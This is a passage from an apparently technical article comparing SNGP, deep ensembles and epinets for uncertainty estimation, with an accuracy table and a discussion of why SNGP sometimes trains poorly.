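| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 40.5% | 41.1% | 44.9% |
| CLINC | 96.5% | 96.6% | 97.5% |
| Bacterial DNA | 84.4% | 85.7% | 87.2% |

The ensemble was the most accurate method on every task, ahead of a single SNGP, so its extra computation improves predictions as well as uncertainty estimates.

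Osband and colleagues, by contrast, found SNGP's accuracy on ImageNet "significantly worse" than other methods', but they don't explain the difference.

An SNGP may train badly with the plain network's training schedule. In 2020, Liu and colleagues had to lower the learning rate on every task, from 0.1 to 0.04 on CIFAR-10, from 0.1 to 0.08 on CIFAR-100, and by half for BERT. A norm bound that is too small also reduces accuracy.

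The tuning objective may also have contributed. Osband and colleagues tuned SNGP on log loss alone, so nothing protected its accuracy directly.

A third option is to average over a few random draws, which, unlike the mean-field formula, can change the predicted class. Suppose the correct class leads by a logit of 1 on average, and the variance of the lead is 10. A single draw then favours the wrong class 38% of the time. If the temperature is low enough that each draw is nearly a vote for one class, averaging ten draws gives the wrong class about 22% of the time, and more draws would reduce this error.

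Other researchers' results also suggest that SNGP's accuracy depends heavily on how well it trains. It was more accurate than plain transformers in tests by Mahfoozi and colleagues, but failed to train properly in those by Mühlematter and colleagues. It is therefore worth training a plain network as well to check that accuracy hasn't dropped, though this adds another training run.

An epinet on a frozen backbone poses much less risk to accuracy. An application can choose the class from the backbone's original logits and use the epinet only to estimate uncertainty. Its accuracy is then exactly that of the original network, even if the epinet trains badly.
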